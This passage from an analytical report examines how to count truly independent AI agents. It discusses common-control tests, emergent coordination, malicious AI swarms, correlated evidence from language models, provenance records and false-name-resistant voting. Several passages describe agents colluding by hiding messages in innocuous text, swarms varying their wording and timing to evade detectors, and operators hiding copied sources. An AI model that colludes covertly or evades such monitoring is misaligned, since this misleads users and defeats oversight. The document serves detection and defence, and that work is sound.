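**Withdrawing an operator.** The analyst asks agent A's operator to stop its servers and suspend its keys for an hour, and gives agent B a new task during that hour. If B also stops, it depends on something that A's operator controls. If B keeps working, it may still have the same owner as A, as with the server test discussed earlier.

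Someone who operates both agents can prepare for a test by keeping the agents' servers and keys separate. A platform would learn more if it froze an account or service itself, without warning, but only if it could do so without harming customers. Reilly proposes a similar test, which checks whether participants can leave an arrangement and keep operating.

### Coordination that develops at run time

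Agents can pass all these tests when they join a platform but become dependent later, even if no operator tells them to coordinate.

According to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, researchers studied populations of agents built from a single model. Randomly paired agents each chose a word and received a reward if their choices matched. They saw only their own recent interactions and did not know they belonged to a larger group. Populations could still converge on one word, sometimes against the agents' individual preferences. In one case, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 reversed their preference only when the group had at least six members.

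The reward encouraged agents to match their partners, so some convergence was to be expected. The group size at which the outcome became predictable ranged from two to around ten thousand agents. A test on a few agents could therefore miss coordination that appears in the full population. An analyst can compare the correlation between agents' errors before and after they interact, and repeat the measurement as the population grows.

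Agents run by different operators may also collude, either openly, for example by agreeing on a price, or secretly, by hiding messages in text that looks ordinary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that agents can carry out coordinated attacks whose parts look innocuous separately. An investigator therefore has to look at the agents' combined actions as well as each agent's record.

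### Detecting coordinated swarms

Coordination is especially hard to detect on social networks, where the agents may imitate unconnected people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents with five features:

- They keep persistent identities and memories.
- They pursue common objectives while varying their tone and content.
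- They adapt to people's reactions and to the platform.
- They need little human supervision.
- They can operate on several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues worry that a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus" by promoting the same idea in many seemingly unrelated communities. People might then adopt the idea because they think most others already believe it. The effect is not certain. Schroeder and colleagues note that during Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but argue that AI could overcome some of the limits on such human-run campaigns.

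Older detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, such as posting the same text at the same time. A swarm of AI agents can avoid this by varying its wording and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring for subtler signs, such as groups of accounts that gradually start promoting the same story. They would test the detectors on simulated social networks containing AI agents and publish audits of the results. Users could choose to see warnings on posts that probably came from a swarm.

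The preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* also proposes simulations before elections and an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. The observatory might detect a campaign that no single platform could see in full.

All these detectors would have trouble distinguishing swarms from real political movements. Thousands of people may post about the same event within minutes because they have all seen the same news. A detector that flags every sudden burst of agreement will silence genuine protests, and it may miss a swarm that spreads its posts over several weeks. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate grassroots movements. They aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, not to prevent it completely.

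### Common control or collusion

Behaviour alone cannot show whether coordinated agents share an operator or have separate operators who are colluding. Ten colluding operators with one agent each could give their agents any instructions that a single operator could give to all ten. The agents would then produce the same prices, votes and posts in both cases, and could respond identically to every test. Even an unexpected question might not distinguish the two cases, because the colluding operators could let one operator answer for the whole group.

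The usual way to tell whether agents are independent is to look for evidence of who can give them orders, such as ownership records, signing keys, payments or private messages. This evidence can be ambiguous. For example, a payment between two operators might be a bribe to join a scheme or a fee for an ordinary service.

For some purposes, it does not matter whether one operator runs all the agents or several operators collude. If ten agents always repeat the same answer, a user gets no more corroboration from ten colluding operators than from one. If those agents control 60% of the votes and always vote together, they decide the current vote in either case.

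The number of votes a group of agents should have depends on whether they share one operator or belong to separate operators who coordinate. Suppose a market gives one vote to each operator. If ten agents belong to one operator, nine of their votes are invalid. If they belong to ten shopkeepers who have agreed to vote together, all ten votes may be valid, just as members of a political party can all vote for the same candidate. Counting the shopkeepers as one operator would deprive nine of them of their votes.

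Whether the agents share an operator also affects how a regulator should respond. A company may generally charge the same price in all its shops, but competition law usually forbids rival companies from agreeing on a price. A regulator that finds ten agents charging the same price therefore needs to know who operates them before deciding whether anyone has broken the law. If the agents belong to colluding rivals, the regulator may be able to break up the scheme by rewarding one for leaving or reporting the others. If they all belong to one company, they have no separate interests for such a reward to appeal to, and the regulator would have to limit how much of the market that company can control.

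## Counting independent evidence instead of reports

When people count agents because their agreement seems to confirm a claim, they want to know how much separate evidence the agents have. The number of operators doesn't measure this, because agents run by different operators may all have read the same document, and a single operator's agents may have read unrelated ones.

Bara's August 2026 preprint is probably the most useful treatment of the problem so far. It has a single author, and its experiments used one small language model reading synthetic documents, so the theory is better supported than the numerical results.

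### When a further report adds nothing

An evidence root is an original source from which one or more reports derive, such as a firm's accounts or a set of sensor readings. Bara calls a new report an "epistemic Sybil" if it carries no information about the question beyond the reports already held. In symbols:

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown truth, *R* is the set of reports already held, and *Z* is a new report. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *Z* would reduce uncertainty about Θ for somebody who already knows *R*.

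The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded. A rival's agent adds no evidence by restating in new words a credit-rating report that the user already has, but the user's own second agent does add evidence if it brings in new payment data.

A report's value also depends on what the user already has. The full text of the credit-rating report would be worthless to someone who has read it but valuable to someone who has seen only a poor summary. So it would be a mistake to discard every report after the first from each source. But Bara notes that all the reports derived from a source, taken together, cannot contain more information about the question than the source itself.

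This quantity is usually impossible to calculate, because doing so requires knowing how the truth, the sources and the reports are statistically related. The definition is still useful as a target for counts of evidence.

### Why agreement does not reveal copying

Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, answer yes to a question for which yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand.

If the second agent copied the first, its answer adds no evidence, and the user should be 70% confident. If the two are independent, both would say yes 49% of the time when the correct answer is yes (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% of the time when it is no (0.3 × 0.3). The user should then be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%, confident.

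The reports look identical in the two cases, so a rule that uses only the reports and the agents' accuracy must give the same confidence in both. Bara proves that any such rule will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases. An answer of about 77% is halfway between the two correct answers, and choosing at random between several answers does no better on average.

Knowing how common copying is helps a little. If half of all second reports are copies, the right confidence after two yeses is about 75%, compared with 70% for a pair known to be copies and 84.5% for a pair known to be independent. The figure is closer to 70% because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Copies always agree, while independent agents with this accuracy agree only 58% of the time, so agreement raises the chance that the second report is a copy from 50% to 63%. But 75% is right only on average,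 and is too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair.

Bara rules out a method that works in every case using only the content of reports. As with Yaish and colleagues' theorem about shares, outside information about where the reports came from would help, but a better formula would not. Content may still provide clues, since two agents that misspell an obscure name in the same way probably have a common source.

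### What rereading one source is worth

Between an exact copy and an independent report lies a common case, in which several agents read the same document and each makes its own mistakes. Bara models this for numerical estimates. The document differs from the truth by a random error with variance *σ*², and each agent's reading of the document adds another error with variance *ν*². If the reading errors are independent, the average of *m* readings has an error variance of:

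*σ*² + *ν*²/*m*

More readings shrink the second term but not the first, because even careful readers cannot correct an error that was already in the document.

Agents built on one base model may also misread the document in the same way. If their reading errors have a correlation of *γ*, the variance becomes:

*σ*² + *γν*² + (1 − *γ*)*ν*²/*m*

Now the errors that the readers have in common also survive the averaging, which lowers the ceiling on what rereading can achieve.

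The number of independent reports that *m* reports are worth is the variance of a single report divided by the variance of their average. This gives the same result as the correlation-adjusted count in the previous section. Bara estimated a *σ*² of 2,519, a *ν*² of 5,108 and a *γ* of 0.719, so one report has a variance of 7,627. If reading errors were independent, the average of 32 reports would have a variance of 2,519 + 5,108/32, or about 2,679. The 32 reports would then be worth 7,627 / 2,679, or about 2.85 independent ones. The table shows how much lower the values are with the measured correlation included.

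| Reports from one document | Worth if reading errors are independent | Worth with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

A second reading by the same model is worth about a tenth of an independent report, and the next 30 readings together are worth slightly more than that. Using a different company's model for the second reading might help more, but Bara did not test this, and the gain could be modest because leading models from different companies make correlated errors.

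### Tests with a language model

To get these estimates, Bara generated memos about fictional companies and had a small model of the Haiku class read them in more than 20,000 calls. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the agent had to work out the total. Because the companies did not exist, the model could not know the answers from its training. The memos were slightly wrong about the true revenue, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50.

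The first experiment combined between one and 32 reports on a single memo into a 95% interval for the true revenue, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. When the calculation treated the reports as independent, intervals from one report contained the true value 94.0% of the time, but intervals from 32 reports did so only 26.3% of the time. The intervals had become much narrower, although averaging 32 reports reduced the variance of the error by only about 18%.

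A calculation that allowed for the common memo but assumed independent reading errors did much better, though its coverage sometimes fell to 85.0%. Adding the correlation of 0.719 brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler calculation fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of memos, which makes the result more credible.

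The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the calculation that assumed independence had 40.0% coverage, compared with 86.0% for the one that allowed for common sources. With 16 memos, one for each report, both had 92.7% coverage. So a large number of reports does no harm if each has its own source.

These experiments are good evidence that counting reports can produce severe overconfidence. The value of 1.22 is much less likely to carry over to other work, because it depends on how accurate the documents are, how hard they are to read, and which model reads them.

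### Why wording is a poor guide to common sources

One shortcut is to group reports that read alike and count the groups. Bara tested this with a filter that converts each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups explanations whose numbers are close. Each test used four reports that came from either one memo or four, with explanations worded either similarly or differently.

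Varying the wording raised the filter's average count by 1.425 groups. Raising the true number of memos from one to four increased it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the filter merged 62% of pairs with different sources but similar wording, and split 85% of pairs with the same source but dissimilar wording. No other threshold brought the higher error rate below 84.6%.

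This result shows that a deliberate change of wording can fool such a filter completely, but not how well the filter would do on agents' natural explanations. To control the wording, Bara replaced those explanations with stock text generated without reference to the individual reports. The text therefore contained hardly any trace of which memo an agent had read, and the filter had little chance of finding one.

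In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested filters on real news by having three language models rewrite each of 200 articles. A filter that looks for matching runs of words caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites.

A test that compares names, dates and figures worked better. It classifies a later article as a copy of an earlier one if fewer than 40% of the later article's names, dates and figures are new. It detected between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles about the same event. When the rewriting model invented a few extra details, the detection rate fell from 91% to 74%.

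However, the test detected only 17% of the article pairs in which journalists had worked from a common source, such as a press release. Journalists usually add names and figures of their own, so their articles look independent even when the central claim has a single origin. As with other tests of independence, finding no match is only weak evidence that the reports are independent.

Even a good filter can fail if a rule depends on counting sources exactly. Suppose a system accepts any claim that has two sources, and an attacker publishes ten reprints of a false story. If the filter has a 92% chance of detecting each reprint, there is a 57% chance that it will miss at least one and count it as the second source. Publishing more copies would increase that chance.

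### Recording where reports come from

Recording sources as agents work is more reliable than guessing them afterwards. Each report should list the original sources behind it, and an agent that summarises other reports should pass their lists on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) points out that when agents compile a knowledge base, the steps that transform each claim are known, so the system can record them.

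*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule for using such lists: two claims are independent only if each has at least one recognised source and they share none. Without the first condition, a claim with no recorded source would count as independent of everything. The rule is conservative because a single shared source is enough to fail it. If one analyst has read the accounts and the rating report, and another has read the rating report and bank payment data, their claims do not count as independent, even though each analyst has read something the other has not.

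Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample. When they labelled 150 of the matching pairs, the most common reasons were that both outlets had used the same news agency story or had the same owner. Ten agents that cite ten news sites may therefore have only one source between them, so the record of each agent's sources should name any agency story behind the articles as well as their web addresses.

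Medical reviewers already count trials instead of reports. One clinical trial can produce a main paper, a safety analysis and several follow-ups. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link these reports and count them as one trial. Linking reports is easier for trials than for most other kinds of evidence because trials often have registration numbers.

An agent should also record which connections it has added itself, so that a later reader does not mistake its inference for a fact that several agents had verified. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests this after an experiment in which agents read a common feed. They accepted a rumour more than half of the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers.

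### Why telling the model is not enough

Once a system has recorded its sources, the easiest way to use that record is to tell the model that combines the reports which ones share a source. However, models often fail to act on this information.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a paper on a medical treatment, along with one later paper from the same trial and one from a different trial. For each of three treatments, the model correctly identified the paper from the different trial in all ten attempts. When asked to combine the evidence, however, it treated the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. Explicitly telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none on each of two further treatments. The study covered too few treatments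 to show how common the error is.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found a similar gap across 13 models. Models that were almost equally good at recognising which source was more reliable differed greatly in how much reliability affected their judgements.

Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story reduced this only to 82%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without the note. With the note, it accepted none of them, but it also rejected all the true claims. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to doubt the claims instead of using it to count sources.

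Removing the copies before the model sees them works better. In a test with claims inserted into real news articles, Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 67% to 14% when the copies were machine rewrites, and to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, that share fell by 10 points, because repetition had also been persuading it of true claims.

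An analyst can check any system for this problem by adding reports in stages. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) sets out two requirements that could serve as the test. First, reports that only repeat existing evidence should not change the system's confidence. Second, a report based on a new source should change that confidence by the same amount, no matter how often the old evidence has been repeated.

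### Discounting reports from one source

Keeping one report per source is correct for exact copies, but it wastes information when the other reports add something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much information it wastes on yes-or-no questions when each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows what a second and a third agreeing report from one source are worth, as fractions of an independent report. The correlation in the table is between whether one report is right and whether another is.

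| Correlation between reports from one source | Second report | Third report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For yes-or-no questions, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.70 independent ones. Bara's formula would overcount slightly, giving 1.88, because it is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors.

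Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not need the instruction, because they calculated the right probability almost every time when given the exact reliability and correlation of the reports. When the reports were independent, the instruction made these models discard useful evidence, which added 0.044 to the average squared error of their probabilities, on top of an unavoidable 0.133. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports, so the instruction helped it at correlations of 0.6 and 1 but made it less accurate at 0 and 0.3.

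Analysts rarely know the exact correlation. When Shao and colleagues described it only in words, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in fewer than half the cases. It is better to estimate the correlation by having the agents read documents with known contents, then do the discounting in ordinary code instead of leaving it to the model.

For example, suppose 16 agents built on one model each estimate a company's revenue. Eight read document A, three read document B, one read document C, and four give no source. With Bara's estimates, the eight reports on A count as 1.20 independent reports, the three on B as 1.14, and the one on C as 1. Together, the 12 reports with known sources count as about 3.3. This assumes that the agents' errors on different documents are unrelated. If the model tends to make the same error on every document, such as failing to subtract refunds, the true number is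 lower.

### When the source is unknown

The four agents without a source might have read four new documents, which would raise the total to 7.3. They might also have copied reports the analyst already has, which would leave it at 3.3. Bara recommends conservative methods in such cases, which here means using 3.3 until the agents show where their information came from.

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have a standard method for this problem, called covariance intersection. It produces an estimate that does not understate the uncertainty, whatever the unknown correlation is. If two equally precise measurements of one quantity are combined, the estimate gets the same uncertainty as a single measurement, because the second might contain exactly the same error as the first.

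This caution can lead people to wait when they ought to act. In the earlier example with two agreeing agents, the conservative answer is 70%, even if the agents are independent and 84.5% would be justified, so someone who acts only above 80% would wait. It may be better to risk overconfidence when waiting is dangerous, as with two smoke alarms, but the conservative answer is better when acting on a false claim would do more damage than a delay.

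### Hidden, false and confidential sources

Even a complete and honest record of sources can miss a common cause. Bara gives two examples: datasets that sample the same population, and sensors affected by the same environmental noise. Agents can also share a common cause through their model's training. An agent asked to summarise a document may correct it or add to it using what the model learned in training. The addition may be valuable the first time, but every agent on that model can make the same one, and a list of documents won't show where it came from.

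Selection can also make accurate records misleading. Suppose an operator finds 20 documents, ten for a claim and ten against it, and gives each of its ten agents a different supporting document. Every agent reports truthfully, and no two share a source. But a user who sees only these ten reports will think the evidence is strong when it is evenly balanced. So who operates the agents can matter even when the purpose is corroboration, if the operators have an interest in the answer.

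Operators may also lie about their sources. If a system gives more weight to independent evidence, an agent gains influence by hiding that it copied. An operator can also create fake sources, for instance by publishing the same invented story on 20 websites in different words. These sources are themselves Sybils, and Bara acknowledges that only an outside constraint on who can create a source would prevent this. For example, a hospital could sign its data, or a sensor could sign its readings with a key built into the hardware. For ordinary web pages, the analyst has to investigate who controls the publishers, with the same methods and difficulties as for agents.

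Collusion is even harder to detect, because colluding sources don't need to copy anything. In tests by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 62% of the false claims that two sources had agreed on before the filter removed copies, and 61% afterwards.

Some honest participants cannot reveal their sources. A journalist may want to show that two reports came from different informants without naming either, and a firm may not want competitors to know whose data it buys. Bara suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that two lists of sources do not overlap while keeping the lists secret. Such a proof would show only that the entries differ, so an informant who appears under two names would count as two people. An editor who knows both informants could check for this, but everyone else would then have to trust the editor.

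## Combining the tests into a count that can be defended

After running several of these tests, an analyst has a list of agents and several sets of links between them. The next step is to use those links to count the separate participants. A made-up population can show how to do this and where the count can go wrong.

A market has 100 agents of equal weight. Operator A runs 60 of them, 50 on models of lineage 1 and 10 on lineage 2. Each of the other 40 agents has its own operator, with 20 agents on lineage 2 and 20 on lineage 3. For now, assume that the analyst knows all this for certain.

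| Count by | Shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 100 of 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Operator | One of 60%, 40 of 1% | 0.364 | 2.7 |
| Lineage | 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |

The last two numbers are close only by coincidence. If A moved its ten agents on lineage 2 to lineage 1, the count by lineage would fall to 2.3 and the count by operator would stay the same. If A instead sold those ten agents to ten new owners, only the count by operator would change, rising to 3.9.

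Each number also omits the dependence that the other measures. The count by operator treats the 20 agents on lineage 3 as unrelated, although one flaw in their model could affect them all. The count by lineage does not reflect that A controls agents in two lineages.

### Allowing for partial similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem. Ten closely related species make a less diverse community than ten unrelated ones, but a formula that uses only the species' shares gives both the same number. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of measures that also uses the similarity between each pair of species, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The version that corresponds to the HHI is:

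effective number = 1 / ΣΣ *pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of two agents and *zᵢⱼ* is their similarity. The sum covers every ordered pair, including each agent paired with itself, so it is the average similarity between two agents drawn at random.

For the market, the analyst might give two agents a similarity of 1 if they have the same operator, 0.5 if they have different operators but the same lineage, and 0 otherwise. The 10,000 ordered pairs then contribute as follows:

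- A's agents form 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs with one another, which contribute 3,600.
- Each of the other 40 agents is identical to itself, which contributes 40.
- There are 1,160 pairs with the same lineage but different operators. At 0.5 each, they contribute 580.
- The remaining 5,200 pairs contribute nothing.

The average similarity is 4,220 / 10,000, or 0.422, which gives an effective number of about 2.4. This means the market is as diverse as one with 2.4 equal participants that have nothing in common.

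This number cannot exceed the ordinary effective number over the same agents, because similarities can only add to the sum. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the measure to places in AI-generated images, states this relationship backwards. Setting every similarity between different agents to 0 gives 100 again. A count by identifier therefore assumes that different agents are completely dissimilar, and *Entropy and Diversity* calls the equivalent assumption about species very crude.

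### Why copies no longer raise the number

Splitting a share into *a* and *b* lowers the HHI by 2*ab*. The new measure also counts the similarity between the two parts, which adds 2*abz*. If the analyst knows that the parts have the same operator, *z* is 1 and this term exactly offsets the reduction. The parts' similarities to everyone else add up to the same total as before. Operator A can therefore divide its 60% among 60 identifiers or 6,000 without changing the result.

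This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Yaish and colleagues, which covers only functions of the shares. The similarities are outside information about who operates each agent and which model it uses.

The main difficulty is now estimating the similarities rather than choosing a formula. If the analyst gives A's agents a similarity of 0.9 to one another instead of 1, the effective number rises only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6. If the analyst misses A's common control completely but still detects the lineages, it rises to 5.1, and if the analyst misses both, it returns to 100.

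### How much depends on the 0.5

Nobody has measured how alike two agents are when they share a lineage but have different operators, so 0.5 is only a placeholder. The table shows the effect of changing it, in the whole market and in a market without A.

| Similarity for shared lineage | All 100 agents | The 40 other agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
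| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The choice of value hardly affects the result while A dominates the market, because A's agents account for most of the sum. Without A, this choice affects the result more than anything else does, and the result can be anywhere from 2 to 40. An analyst should therefore calculate the result with several values before deciding how much effort to spend on estimating the right one.

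One way to replace the guess is to use a family tree. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) suggests setting the similarity between two species to the proportion of evolutionary time before they diverged. For models, the equivalent might be the proportion of training they share. If a developer trains a base model on 2 trillion tokens and then trains a descendant of it on another 500 billion, the two would have a similarity of 0.8. However, this figure doesn't show whether the last 500 billion tokens removed the flaw the analyst is worried about.

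If a test measures the distance between two agents instead of their similarity, *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard conversion, in which the similarity is *e*^(−*u* × distance). The analyst chooses the scaling factor *u*, which still involves guesswork. Doubling *u* turns a similarity of 0.5 into 0.25, which would raise the figure for the 40 agents from 3.8 to 7.0.

The correlation between the agents' errors is probably the best choice for corroboration. If it is the same for every pair of equally weighted agents, the measure gives the correlation-adjusted count from the section on behaviour.

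For many purposes, the analyst doesn't need a combined count. The right count is 2.7 for a vote and 2.6 for resistance to a flaw in a model. The combined count of 2.4 is useful only to someone who is worried about both at once and can say how much worse one is than the other.

### How false links multiply

In practice, the analyst has to infer the links from tests that make mistakes, and the number of pairs to test grows much faster than the number of agents. 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. If all the agents are independent and a test wrongly links 1% of pairs, it produces about 5,000 false links, and each agent is linked to about ten others on average.

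The usual next step is to merge all agents that are linked, even indirectly, into one cluster. With ten false links per agent, practically all 1,000 agents join a single cluster, and the effective number falls from 1,000 to 1. The table shows approximate results for lower error rates, assuming that the false links occur at random.

| Pairs wrongly linked | False links | False links per agent | Effective number (true value 1,000) |
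|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.05% | 250 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.1 | 900 |

The collapse is sudden and begins when agents average more than one false link each, which happens here at an error rate of about 0.1%. In a larger population, it begins at a lower error rate. With the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook listed, that rate would be about one in 1.5 million. Many tests that look accurate on a few hundred pairs are therefore useless for merging a whole population. Stemma, for example, had a false-alarm rate of 1% at the threshold its researchers used.

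Merging can also go too far even when every link is correct. In the market of 100 agents, A's ten agents on lineage 2 connect A's other 50 to the 20 independent agents on that lineage. Merging all agents that share an operator or a lineage gives one cluster of 80 agents and one of 20, with an effective number of 1.5. Yet the 20 independent agents share neither an operator nor a lineage with A's 50 agents on lineage 1. The similarity-sensitive measure avoids this mistake because it doesn't treat two agents as alike just because both resemble a third.

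### Keeping false links under control

The simplest remedy is to set a stricter threshold for the evidence required for each link. This misses more real links, but large fleets can still be grouped because merging connected agents doesn't require finding every link between them. If a test finds only 10% of the links among A's 60 agents, each agent is still linked to about six others, and nearly all 60 end up in one cluster. An operator with two agents has only one link to find, so the same test would miss it nine times out of ten. Strict thresholds therefore suit an analyst looking for a dominant operator better than one enforcing a limit of one agent per operator.

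Requiring two tests to agree before linking a pair of agents reduces false links. If each test wrongly links 1% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, both wrongly link only 0.01% of pairs, which leaves about 50 false links among 1,000 agents. But mistakes are often related, as when two customers of one platform share both its server and its funding wallet. If each test detects 80% of real links, requiring both also reduces detection to about 64%.

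The analyst should not count evidence that an operator can write for itself, including evidence that an agent is genuine. Xiong and colleagues looked at 770 reviews on Base that included a self-declared proof of payment. Their funding-wallet rule flagged 92.6% of them, almost the same rate as for reviews with no evidence of any interaction. The rule may flag too many reviews, but the declared payments did not distinguish the two groups.

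**Requiring shared links.** The analyst can also merge two linked agents only if both are linked to at least two of the same other agents. With 1,000 independent agents and 5,000 random false links, only about 23 of the links would meet this condition. Links within real fleets meet it easily. If the test detects 60% of the links among A's agents, two of them will both be linked to about 21 of the others. The rule misses fleets of fewer than four agents, and an operator who knows about it could keep agents in small groups with separate wallets and servers.

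Any remedy the analyst chooses needs to be tested on agents known to be independent, at the scale of the real population. Burnat and Davidson (2026) recommend this kind of check for training-data markets in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. They simulate separate providers, link those with similar data, and count how many clusters mix different owners. They would use a similarity threshold only if fewer than 10% of clusters mix owners and the threshold is loose enough to catch real near-copies.

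### Who is harmed by each mistake

People who are falsely merged may lose votes or payments. They may find it hard to prove their independence, because the evidence against them is usually something innocent that they really do share. A rival could also cause a false merge on purpose, for example by sending a newcomer its first funds from the rival's own wallet.

The harm from a false split is spread across more people. A hidden operator keeps votes or payments it should not have, so everyone else has slightly less, and people who rely on the count overestimate how many independent actors there are. No one person has much reason to complain, so a platform that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will gradually merge too few identifiers.

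Burnat and Davidson found that false merges can help attackers. In their simulated market, eight providers were paid for their data, and one of them submitted near-copies under extra names. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received by acting honestly. Without any defence, the multiple was 1.71.

| | No false merges | 5% false merges | 20% false merges | 40% false merges |
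|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false splits | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
| 40% false splits | 1.13 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Missing 40% of the real links did little damage, but 20% false merges made the defence worse than having none, because the market divided each cluster's payment equally among the names in it. If it wrongly merges an honest provider with an attacker who has three names, the attacker gets three quarters of their joint payment. In a separate run with 20% false merges, dividing the payment according to how much original data each name owned reduced the damage, lowering the multiple from 1.80 to 1.38.

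The false merges in these simulations were random, whereas real ones would be concentrated among providers with similar data. But the lesson probably applies to votes as well. If a platform merged agents and let a majority of the merged names decide their joint vote, it would give that vote to whoever has the most names.

### What to report

A count that other people will rely on should give a separate number, with a range, for each kind of dependence. It should also include the evidence behind each merge and an expiry date, because owners and models change. For the market of 100 agents, the summary might look like this.

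| Dependence | Estimate | Range | What the range allows for | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | 2.7 | 2.0–3.9 | Ten more agents may belong to A, or ten of A's 60 may not | Three months |
| Training lineage | 2.6 | 1.7–2.6 | Lineage 3 may descend from lineage 1 | Six months, or until a model changes |
| Common sources | Not tested | – | – | – |

The low end of the range for common control assumes that A secretly runs ten of the 40 supposedly independent agents. The analyst could get that figure by planting fleets and measuring how many agents the tests miss. The high end assumes that the ten agents on lineage 2, which the analyst has linked to A only by a funding wallet, have ten separate owners. Reporting only the low end would be a mistake, because the count is an upper bound only if every merge is correct.

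An untested dependence needs its own row. Readers will otherwise assume that the analyst looked for it and found nothing.

The evidence behind a merge should be specific enough for the operator to challenge. Operator A can try to refute the claim that its first 50 agents use one signing key, but it can't do the same with "our model gives these agents a risk score of 0.87". The analyst may have to share the full details only with the operators concerned, because publishing them would show other operators what to avoid and might expose people's names. Since a published index gives people a reason to create fake participants, the analyst should decide which similarities and thresholds to use before seeing how they affect the result.

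A decision can be clear even when the range is wide. Suppose the market holds a vote with one vote per operator, and all the agents labelled as A's disagree with the other 40. A's side loses 40 to 1, or 40 to 11 if ten of those agents turn out to be independent. For a vote, it may therefore be more useful to estimate the probability that hidden identities changed the outcome. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* takes this approach for votes between two options. It models each voter as having a random number of identities and calls for a statistical test of whether the result is correct.

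### Voting rules that give extra names little power

Some links will remain doubtful after every test. A platform can then choose a rule that gives an operator little reason to use extra identifiers, so that a wrong count does less harm. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody benefits from taking part under more than one name. The idea comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that work well even when participants act strategically.

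*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) explains that this requirement is very demanding for votes. Majority voting fails it, because anyone can win by adding enough names. With two options, the best rule that passes is the unanimity rule. An option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise the platform flips a coin. An operator who disagrees with everyone else can force the coin flip with one vote, and further votes change nothing. In the market, A would have a 50% chance of beating the other 40 operators whether it voted once or 60 times.

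But honest voters also have almost no influence. Even if 100 people want one option and only one person wants the other, a coin flip decides. With three or more options the result is even worse, because the best available rule picks two of them at random and applies the unanimity rule to those.

Auctions have a similar problem when bidders want combinations of items. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an auction in which each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. One bidder offers $100 for a pair of items. A rival values the pair at $80 and should lose, but bids $80 for each item under two names. The rival wins both and pays only $20 for each, because $20 plus the other name's $80 matches the $100 offer. The simplest false-name-proof alternative sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Extra names can then only raise the price, but items that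 the winner doesn't need go to waste. No false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always give them to the people who value them most.

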